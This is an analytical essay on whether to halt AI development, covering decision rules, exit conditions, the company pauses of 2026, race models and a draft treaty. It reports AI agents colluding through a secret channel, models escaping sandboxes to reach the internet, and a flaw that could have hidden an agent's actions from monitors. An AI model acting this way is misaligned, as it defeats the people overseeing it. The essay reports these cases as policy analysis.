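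Defenders can read the condition differently. On Aldred's interpretation, as reported by the Internet Encyclopedia, people count as caring little about the gains if they think no gain could outweigh an outcome as bad as the one they fear. Someone who thinks nothing could make up for human extinction can then accept that AI might cure every disease and still apply maximin. This reading keeps Gardiner's rule available, but it assumes an answer to the main moral disagreement, because someone who would accept a small risk of extinction to save billions of living people does not rank the outcomes that way.

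Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but the halt must also guarantee a minimum that people can accept. Many would accept a world much like today's, though Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient is meant to change their minds. A halt can't guarantee even that world, because some other catastrophe could still happen.

The requirement of realism excludes alien invasions and similar fantasies. But deciding what is realistic takes some judgement of likelihood, which the rule was supposed to work without. People who count an AI takeover as realistic because many experts do should apply the same standard to a war or pandemic during a halt.

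Past uses of the rule are a reason to apply it carefully. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops could meet his conditions, and Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now "look badly out of date". *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture what people mean by precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigation captures it better. Applied to AI, that would suggest separate safeguards instead of one rule for deciding whether to stop.

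Sunstein also thinks Gardiner's rule is close to trivial if people take the condition about gains literally, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. He would relax the condition and ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding the worse one. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures against an AI catastrophe can be reasonable, but he doesn't say that they must include a halt.

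### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi rejected maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He thought people should assign their own probabilities and pick the option with the best expected result. His main objection was that maximin lets the worst case decide everything, however unlikely it is, so anyone who followed it could never cross a street. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that would require a flight there. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job.

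Harsanyi adds that maximin leads to sensible choices only when a calculation with probabilities would lead to roughly the same ones. If he is right, maximin has no advantage over that calculation in those cases and leads to worse choices in others.

Defenders of maximin reply that Harsanyi's traveller knows plane crashes are rare, whereas nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Sunstein accepts this reply when no probabilities can be given. He sides with Harsanyi when people can establish that the risk is low, because maximin would still have them make any sacrifice to remove it.

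Another reply, associated with the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Milton Friedman, is that pure uncertainty doesn't exist, because every choice reveals a probability. In the first table, somebody who strictly prefers building acts as if AI were more likely than not to be safe. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, but those probabilities wouldn't measure how dangerous the street is. Similarly, a government that halts AI would reveal how it weighs the danger, but its decision wouldn't be evidence that the danger is large.

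People can also give worst cases extra weight without claiming that the probabilities are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, or deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are imprecise, from risk avoidance, or caring more about bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Someone who is risk-avoidant can support a halt at a stated 10% risk without arguing that the 10% is meaningless.

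### A range instead of a number

An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, a middle ground between a single number and total ignorance. Someone might say that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 50%, and decline to be more exact. Dominitz and Manski give a general reason for using a range, which is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The range is easier to defend than a flat 10%, but it may not be enough to decide what to do.

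Suppose success pays 100, a halt pays 0, and a catastrophe now costs 1,000. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected payoff from building is

100 − 1,100p

This is 89 at a 1% risk and −450 at 50%. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six rules for such cases. Four of them give these results for the invented payoffs:

| Rule | How it treats the range | Result |
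|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Judges each option by its lowest expected payoff | Halt |
| Γ-maximax | Judges each option by its highest expected payoff | Build |
| Maximality | Rejects an option only if a single rival does better at every probability in the range | Either |
| E-admissibility | Accepts any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either |

E-admissibility and maximality can give different answers when there is a third option. Suppose a slower pace has a value of 20 if AI is safe and −250 if it isn't. Building is better than the slower pace when the risk is low, and halting is better when the risk is high, so at every probability at least one of them is better. E-admissibility therefore rules out the slower pace, while maximality permits it because neither building nor halting is better across the whole range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions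 of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin all reduce to ordinary expected value when the range is a single probability.

With these payoffs, building and halting are equally good at a risk of about 9%. If the range were 1% to 5%, all four rules would favour building, and if it were 10% to 50%, all four would favour a halt. The choice of rule matters only when the range includes the break-even point. Decision theory can't settle the dispute in that case, but research could if it narrowed the range enough to exclude that point.

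Under maximality and E-admissibility, a government with the full 1–50% range *may* either stop or continue development. This is weaker than the prior case's conclusion that development *should* stop, but it also means opponents can't call a halt irrational. The decision then depends on which default people have adopted, which is again the dispute about the burden of proof. Bradley, who applied rules of this kind to climate policy, reached largely negative conclusions and wrote that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

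### Would a tiny risk justify any restriction?

Critics say that if the possibility of extinction is enough to justify halting AI, a tiny chance of extinction would justify halting anything. They often compare the argument for halting to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to make belief in God worthwhile. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a modern version. If the future could contain septillions of beings, a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping them all looks like helping thousands, and so seems to outweigh almost anything a person could do today.

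The charge succeeds against unrestricted maximin, because that rule treats a one-in-a-sextillion disaster like a likely one. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes and tries to remove each of them at any price. It could run out of money before dealing with lesser harms that have a 90% chance of happening. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb 2014) reserves precaution for harm that could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible ruin. That excludes most ordinary hazards, but it sets no minimum probability for the harms that remain.

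Defenders of a halt usually reply that the estimates aren't tiny. The median AI researcher said 10%, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts for total extinction are often around 5%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a global halt, calls the risk "substantial" and predicts that humanity will lose if it faces the challenge soon. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that a risk of 1 in 10 billion might be small enough to raise the suspicions people have about Pascal's wager, but a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is not. People can reason fairly well about a 1% chance, and they buy insurance against less likely events.

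The reply works, but someone who claims that no honest probability exists can't use it, because saying that a risk isn't tiny puts a lower bound on it. Defenders of the prior case can stay mostly modest by claiming only that the chance is at least, say, 1%, but they then have to defend that bound against sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. They also have to show that a halt would remove a good part of the risk, since a 10% danger doesn't justify a restriction that would lower it by only one part in a billion.

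A lower bound of 1% is also far from enough to justify every restriction. If a halt has a value of 0 and would remove the whole risk, then at a 1% chance of catastrophe, halting is better than building only if the catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as success is good. People who count all future generations may well think extinction is that bad, but those who hold the person-affecting view and expect much longer lives from AI will not.

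## What a halt would be for, and when it would start and end

How much a halt would reduce the danger depends on what people do during it. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) described the agents that attacked Hugging Face and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how they had set up a secret channel and sacrificed themselves for shared goals. Patel replied on X the same week, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He wrote that pausing right then would make an AI takeover more likely, and that anyone who wants a pause needs to explain clearly what it is for.

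Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, if people used it to make sure that those systems were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. This pause resembles Bostrom's late pause, and its purpose implies a start and an end.

Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, had asked Anthropic much the same thing in June, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*. He was responding to *When AI Builds Itself*, a report in which Anthropic discussed a worldwide pause and accepted that a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Hahn complains that the company specified none of these. He asks how much alignment research would have to achieve before work could resume, how well people would have to understand the inside of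 a model, and which institutions would have to exist. He writes that a pause without such conditions is "merely a deferral".

When asked for their plan, supporters of a halt often ask what the alternative plan is. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz accuses the AI companies of having no plan themselves. "Handoverism" is the idea of eventually letting AI systems take charge. He thinks most industry leaders know that people don't want this, have found no stable alternative, and hope that wiser machines will help them work something out. Similarly, Carlsmith says that people who accept that restraining AI might be humanity's only way to survive, but refuse to prepare for it, are planning to die in the scenarios where it is.

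That keeps the case for building from winning by default, but it doesn't answer Patel. A halt needs less of a plan than building does, as long as people can change course later, but its supporters should still be able to explain why the world would be in a better position when it ends than when it starts.

### What people could do with the time

The usual purpose proposed for a halt is to allow time for alignment research. Amodei, who rejects a halt, says a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time. A halt would also leave time for his four priorities, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists as alignment, tools for looking inside models, better testing, and "operational excellence" (fixing problems such as weak monitoring and leaky test environments).

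Sceptics doubt that much of this would happen, because safety research depends on the experience of building new systems and watching people use them. This objection has some merit, but researchers are far from learning all they can from the systems they have. *We're Not Ready*, an essay that favours pausing in principle, argues that they can already learn a huge amount from today's most advanced models. Existing models can also do some of the research, as in the August experiments. A halt strict enough to forbid such experiments would lose most of this benefit.

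Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in making people smarter. They think today's researchers can't solve the problem, but more capable ones might. Enhanced humans would at least start out with human values, and producing them would not require a more powerful AI. But a child born next year with genes chosen for intelligence would not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. A method that worked on adults would be quicker, but nobody has one. Carlsmith adds that the enhanced researchers would eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, and someone would still have to decide which experiments were safe. Enhancement could put more capable people in charge of that decision.

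The time could also go into building institutions, such as an inspectorate that can verify a treaty or a regulator that can judge a safety case. Hahn points out that nuclear weapons inspection regimes took decades to build and still have serious gaps. He also thinks that people who rely on current AI to research policy and weigh evidence may be losing the judgement that such institutions need. He offers no measurements, but if he is right, a halt on new models would not stop that loss, because the existing ones would remain in use.

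A halt could also serve to change the direction of AI development. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, to forgo AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. A halt on AI with all three properties would then need no end date, since people would pursue cures and growth with narrower systems. Carlsmith suspects that people would give up more of AI's benefits this way than Aguirre hopes. But if tool AI turned out to be nearly as useful, the objection that a halt would delay cures would be much weaker.

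The simplest answer to Patel is that avoiding death is reason enough to halt, even without a plan for what comes next. Häggström's driver can stop in the fog before he knows another route. This answer is enough while the halt lasts, but Carlsmith doubts that anyone could maintain one for several decades. Too many groups could learn to build dangerous AI, a new government could pull out of an agreement, and inspectors can't easily tell whether researchers have stopped improving algorithms.

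Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide halt has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. It would last about 33 years on average, with a 40% chance of surviving for 30 years and a 5% chance of surviving for a century. Those years are worth having, and someone who is 60 today and expects little from AI might reasonably ask for nothing more. But if nobody used them to make superintelligence safer or to strengthen the halt, that person's children would face the original danger when it collapsed. The wish not to die is therefore a good reason to do this work during a halt, as well as to start one.

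### Stopping, learning and approving

Carlsmith divides the work of a halt into three parts: preventing dangerous progress ("red-lighting"), doing safety research in the meantime ("safety progress"), and approving the next step once it meets the required standard ("green-lighting"). A government that shut down all AI development indefinitely would be doing only the red-lighting.

A complete shutdown has the advantage of being simpler. Alignment research on real systems can lead to discoveries that make AI more capable, so a halt that permits it needs rules about who may do which experiments, on whose computers, and who may see the results. Approving new systems requires a body with enough expertise to judge them and enough authority to refuse them. The rules and the approval body both create loopholes and give somebody more power over AI.

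Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that a halt should usually include all three. If a halt will probably last years rather than decades, the main thing it can make time for is research on actual AI systems, including research done by AI. He also expects governments to be more willing to join a regime that offers a way forward. He concedes that if the next advances were dangerous enough, it might be worth stopping everything first and working out the rest later.

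He also warns against picturing a single long pause in which researchers solve alignment, followed by a race that resumes as before. He would prefer something like AI companies' own scaling policies, with restraint continuing at every new level of capability. The standards could also change. If unapproved projects were catching up, a regulator might accept weaker evidence from a careful developer.

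*We're Not Ready* describes a similar cycle. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance a small step with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before anyone went further. The whole process might take decades, according to the essay. Developers would have to show only that the next step was safe, as in the step-by-step safety cases that optimists prefer.

### Conditions for ending it

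Most proposals give more detail on how a halt would start than on how it would end. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for scientific consensus and public support before a halt ends. Researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would prevent superintelligence until people could develop it without catastrophic risk, which they think may take decades. Lifland would accept either that draft, which he calls "Plan S", or his own group's "Plan A" for an international slowdown.

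Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a more concrete proposal in March 2026, a bill that would ban the construction of data centres "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

| Proposal | What would end the halt | Who would judge | Could it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named | Perhaps never, if a large minority of experts stays pessimistic |
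| MIRI's draft agreement | Development no longer carries catastrophic risk | The governments that join | Not for decades, on its drafters' view |
| Lifland | A deal for a slowdown, or clear evidence that China will race regardless | The US government, then the parties to any deal | Yes, and failed talks could end the pause quickly |
| Data-centre bill | Comprehensive AI legislation | Congress | Yes, by a vote |
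| *We’re Not Ready* | A way to take one more step with negligible risk | Not settled | Yes, for small steps |

The conditions for ending a halt that are easiest to check have the least to do with safety. Everyone would know whether Congress had passed a law, but the law might be weak, or Congress might fail to agree on one for years. Scientific consensus is more relevant to safety but hard to define, and the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many may dissent. If consensus means that 90% agree, and 15% of experts think superintelligence can never be safe, the halt could not end, whatever the evidence, unless some of them changed their minds.

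Supporters can say this is right, because nobody should build something that might kill everyone while 15% of experts expect it to. That position is consistent, but it is closer to a ban than a moratorium. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagreed even on whether AI should develop faster or slower.

Public support is easier to measure, though there is little of it now. Understanding AI cites an NBC survey in which 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% a negative one. Governments could hold a vote, but a vote in one country would not show that the rest of the world agreed.

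Lifland is unusual in stating how his pause would end if it failed. He hopes an early pause would show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed, the United States would resume development slowly and try to slow China down by other means. This protects against a halt that continues after it has stopped working, but it also means that development could restart because of the US government's judgment of China, without having become any safer.

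Carlsmith's approach implies that a halt should instead end when another year of delay would no longer reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to be worthwhile. He estimates that the reduction must be at least about 0.1 percentage points per year if future generations count, or about 1 point if only people alive now do. He thinks delay would easily achieve this for several years, but maybe not for several decades. This rule discourages people from waiting for perfection, but a regulator would struggle to apply it because nobody can measure a one-point change in a risk that experts put anywhere from almost zero to almost certain.

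### The fear that it would never end

Some opponents of a pause worry more that it would become permanent than that it would fail. They expect the public to demand stricter rules as AI grows more powerful, until an indefinite halt, which sounds extreme today, becomes politically normal. Officials would also have more reason to keep a halt than to lift it. Everyone would blame them if they lifted it and something went wrong, but if they kept it, patients would seldom know which cures they had missed. Precautions can outlast their justification, as happened with the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted about three decades.

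How much this should worry people depends on what they think of a world without superintelligence. Suppose building now has a 50% chance of success, and a halt would raise that to 80% if it ended. Call the probability that it never ends r. With success worth 1, disaster worth 0 and never building worth v, the halt is better when

0.8(1 − r) + vr > 0.5

This ignores everyone who dies during the wait. If v is 0.03, as in Bostrom's simplest case, the halt is better only if r is below about 39%. If v is 0.6, the halt is better even if it is certain to be permanent. So people who expect superintelligence to bring lives of a thousand years have good reason to fear a halt with no way to end it, while people who are fairly content with the world as it is have very little reason to.

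Defenders reply that a halt is much more likely to break down than to last forever. Companies would lobby to end it, patients would campaign against it, and every government would be tempted to leave. Opponents can't easily argue both that a halt would be impossible to enforce and that it would be impossible to lift, unless they mean these as alternatives. Some do mean them that way, and think that a worldwide pause will probably never happen, but that if it did, the powers needed to enforce it would themselves be dangerous. A halt might also permanently stop careful developers while failing to stop reckless ones.

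A less persuasive reply is that a pause with bad side effects is a failed pause, and that nobody is proposing a failed pause. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help us estimate how often real pauses would fail.

Governments could reduce the danger of a permanent halt by making the halt expire unless they renewed it. Supporters would then have to show every few years that it was still doing some good. But a deadlocked legislature would let development restart by doing nothing, even if the systems were no safer. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 had a similar weakness. A mandatory public review, with the halt continuing until a named body decides otherwise, would avoid accidental restarts but do less to prevent a permanent halt, and no arrangement removes both dangers.

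### Building the brakes first

Many people who reject a halt today would like to be able to impose one later. Carlsmith calls developing that ability "building the brakes". MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls it an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI around the world. MIRI's researchers want humanity to use it, while Carlsmith mainly wants the option in case stronger evidence of danger appears. The employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" asked for much the same capacity without committing themselves to either position.

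People who disagree about the danger can agree on preparing for a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% might both support chip registers, inspectors and emergency powers, just as people who expect different numbers of fires all want a fire brigade. Preparation would also weaken the objection based on the second meaning of "no good path", because governments would work out how to halt before they had to.

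Supporters of a pause disagree about when it should start. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies to those who want to save it for later because the models aren't dangerous yet, because supporters have limited political influence and should not spend it early, and because the public might turn against AI safety if a pause did economic harm and no disaster came. The essay answers that nobody can stop "on a dime", since stopping takes time and development continues while people argue. It also suggests that pausing once would make a later pause more likely. The point about delay seems right. If governments need a year to get from a decision to a worldwide stop, they have to decide at least a year before the danger arrives. Both sides are guessing about whether one pause would encourage another or discredit it, which is much harder to predict.

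Fixing the trigger in advance would save some of that time. It would also make it harder for people to talk themselves out of stopping once a profitable model is ready. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of any model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a rule would set both when a halt starts and when it ends. A regulator would have to decide what counts as matching, but a developer would know beforehand what it had to produce.

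A capability threshold works best for dangers that show up in a test. Other dangers develop gradually. People could remain formally in charge of AI research while understanding less and less of it and coming to depend on the systems' own simplified explanations. Armies and economies could grow so reliant on AI that no government would be willing to switch it off. There might be no particular day when a halt should have started, so these dangers require regular reviews as well as thresholds.

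### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026, which gives a little evidence of how halts start and end in practice. OpenAI's pauses began after the Hugging Face attack in July. The company reported in August that it had immediately paused work in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying its largest planned run would wait for "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

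OpenAI's September pause has also ended. The company had suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down. It said it had found no route to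 the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

This is a fair answer, on a small scale, to "pause to do what?", because the pause had a specific cause and people used it to find and fix specific faults. But the repairs mainly made the models easier to contain, and people learned little from them about whether the models could be trusted. The standard for restarting was also modest, because it ruled out only trivial escapes. Outsiders had only partly checked OpenAI's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

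The remaining restriction is that OpenAI will keep its frontier models offline during training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't explain what those safeguards would be. Hahn's complaint about pauses without exit criteria applies here too, though keeping models offline burdens OpenAI much less than a halt would.

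Anthropic also reported a pause, in a post of 31 August. It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after its own models got into outside systems during tests. Its next pause, from November to January, delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

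| Pause | What started it | What stopped | What ended it, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack | Training for release for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and further tests of the models |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Repairs after simulated escapes |
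| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its standards | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes some of what Anthropic is doing with the time. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, plans to move more than a hundred other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It is still running smaller experiments. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with security by January.

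The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Nobody else saw the original date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The post concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The schedule therefore probably did change, but that doesn't help anyone judge whether the model will be safe to train in January.

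OpenAI's decisions also stay inside the organisation. OpenAI says an internal safety group may review them and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

The companies' written pledges have the same problem. Townhall's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (2026) reproduces much of the August letter in which Sanders held the companies to them. OpenAI's pledge let development continue past the critical level once strong safeguards were in place. In early September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks and began releasing it, having concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. That conclusion may have been correct, and the pledge allowed the release. But when the same company decides whether the conditions for starting and ending a halt have been met, the halt can end as soon as it starts.

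Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge six months before Sanders quoted it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had rewritten its scaling policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A trigger set in advance restrains a company only if the company can't rewrite it. Anthropic rewrote this one because its competitors had made no binding promise to stop.

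## Whether rivals would stop too

Governments have the same worry about one another as Anthropic had about its competitors. A halt could be best for everyone if every country joined, and still be a mistake for a country that stopped alone, because its rivals would go on creating the danger and it would have less influence over how they did so.

Getting rival companies to stop is easier when they are all in one country. Commercial rivals rarely hold back voluntarily, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, which cites Boeing hiding the limitations of its 737 Max as it tried to catch up with Airbus. But a law can bind every company at once, which is partly why Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic rules. Rivalry between countries, above all the United States and China, is harder to restrain because no government can legislate for the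 whole world.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In the AI version, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

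In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt whichever animal they expect the other to hunt. Cooperation can last without penalties as long as the hunters trust each other.

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, because a country that rushes to build superintelligence endangers itself too. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. He doesn't put numbers on the worlds that would follow. As an added illustration that comes from no published source, suppose the country values a world order that it leads at 1, one that its rival leads at 0.4, a shared one at 0.7 and extinction at 0. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives:

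| The country's choice | If the rival rushes | If the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The country should rush if its rival rushes and wait if its rival waits, as in a stag hunt. But if the risk when both wait were above about 29% instead of 10%, waiting would be worth less than 0.5, and the country should rush even if its rival waited.

The value of 0.5 for rushing when the rival also rushes assumes that the country would win the race. If each side had an even chance of winning, rushing would be worth 0.33, which is still better than 0.16. A shared risk between 29% and 53% would then create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would rush whatever the other did, although both would be better off waiting. Above 53%, neither would want an agreement to wait. A halt is therefore easier to sustain if people use it to make superintelligence much safer.

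On the figures in the table, the country should wait only if it is more than 72% sure that its rival will wait too. If each side had an even chance of winning a race, 57% would be enough. Even imperfect inspections are useful if they raise each side's confidence above the required level.

Carlsmith notes that slowing down may be the best response to a rival that rushes, if a second project adds its own dangers. Suppose both countries build superintelligence, the two systems fail independently, and either country is equally likely to lead afterwards. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which makes rushing worth 0.14, slightly less than the 0.16 from waiting.

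He doesn't claim that the incentives actually favour restraint. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary may race regardless of what others do, and may not want a joint halt. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rivals will race has a reason to race too.

A country with a lead could slow down without any agreement and use the time to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasted. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Carlsmith adds that a developer could leave the race and do safety research for everyone's benefit, but developers who stayed in the race would still pose the original danger.

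### A model of a superintelligence moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, examines when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if anyone loses control of a superintelligence.

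W is the winner's advantage. It ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control, and it can be greater than 1. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins has none. Racing also makes a state faster, but speed is less likely to determine the winner when technical uncertainty, σ (sigma), is high, meaning that the route to superintelligence is unclear.

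If its rival pauses, a state should pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / 0.15 − 1

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)q / 0.15 − 1

Here B is 0.15/σ, the strategic value of the extra speed, and q is the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. For two evenly matched states, q is 0.5, and the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Technical uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pause even if the rival races, when C is above |
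|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Evenly matched states both race if C is below the lower threshold and both pause if it is above the higher one. Between the thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Reducing the winner's advantage favours pausing because states have less to fear from losing. Greater uncertainty also favours pausing because recklessness is less likely to bring victory.

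In the first row, a state should join a rival's pause only if the gap in value between victory and catastrophe is at least about 2.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. For it to pause alone, the ratio must be almost ten. Both conditions are easily met for someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than living under a rival's dominance, but someone who thinks the two are about equally bad will favour racing.

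An uneven race can have a worse result. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leading state would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. Once C is above about 1, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the trailing state should keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. For values of C in between, only the leader pauses, which is the outcome opponents of a unilateral halt fear.

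The preprint lists several of the model's simplifications: both states face the same known cost, no third country takes part, governments act like single people and face no elections, and the race ends as soon as anyone succeeds. The model also assumes that pausing removes all danger, yet one state still ends up with superintelligence after both have paused, so it describes very careful development better than a moratorium. It further assumes that more reckless development is faster. Doubling the risk of racing to 30% therefore lowers the first threshold in the top row from 1.6 to 0.6, but raises the second from 8.9 to about 21.

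The preprint argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Its evidence includes the 2023 AI safety summit, new government safety institutes and a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll supports the claim about public concern, but whether countries race or pause depends on what their governments believe.

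### What an agreement would require

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows how much two governments that distrust each other would have to accept. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to include every other country. They would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus and can veto a technical body's decisions. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections, so the system depends on each country letting the other inspect it.

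The main limits apply to the total number of calculations that developers use to train a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so these limits would forbid training on a scale that companies had already passed by 2025. People could still use existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

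Governments would have to find the AI chips that already exist and track new ones as factories make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the chips to check whether companies were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

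The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. It would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

Chips are fairly easy to monitor. They are expensive and specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and a leading developer needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Better training methods are much harder to detect, because a researcher can develop an idea on a small computer and pass it on in a conversation. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect them. They think this is workable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people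 have the necessary skills.

The limits on computing power would not stay effective without the research ban. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of such progress, the same capability would take one eighty-first of the operations, which those sixteen chips could perform in about 18 days. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

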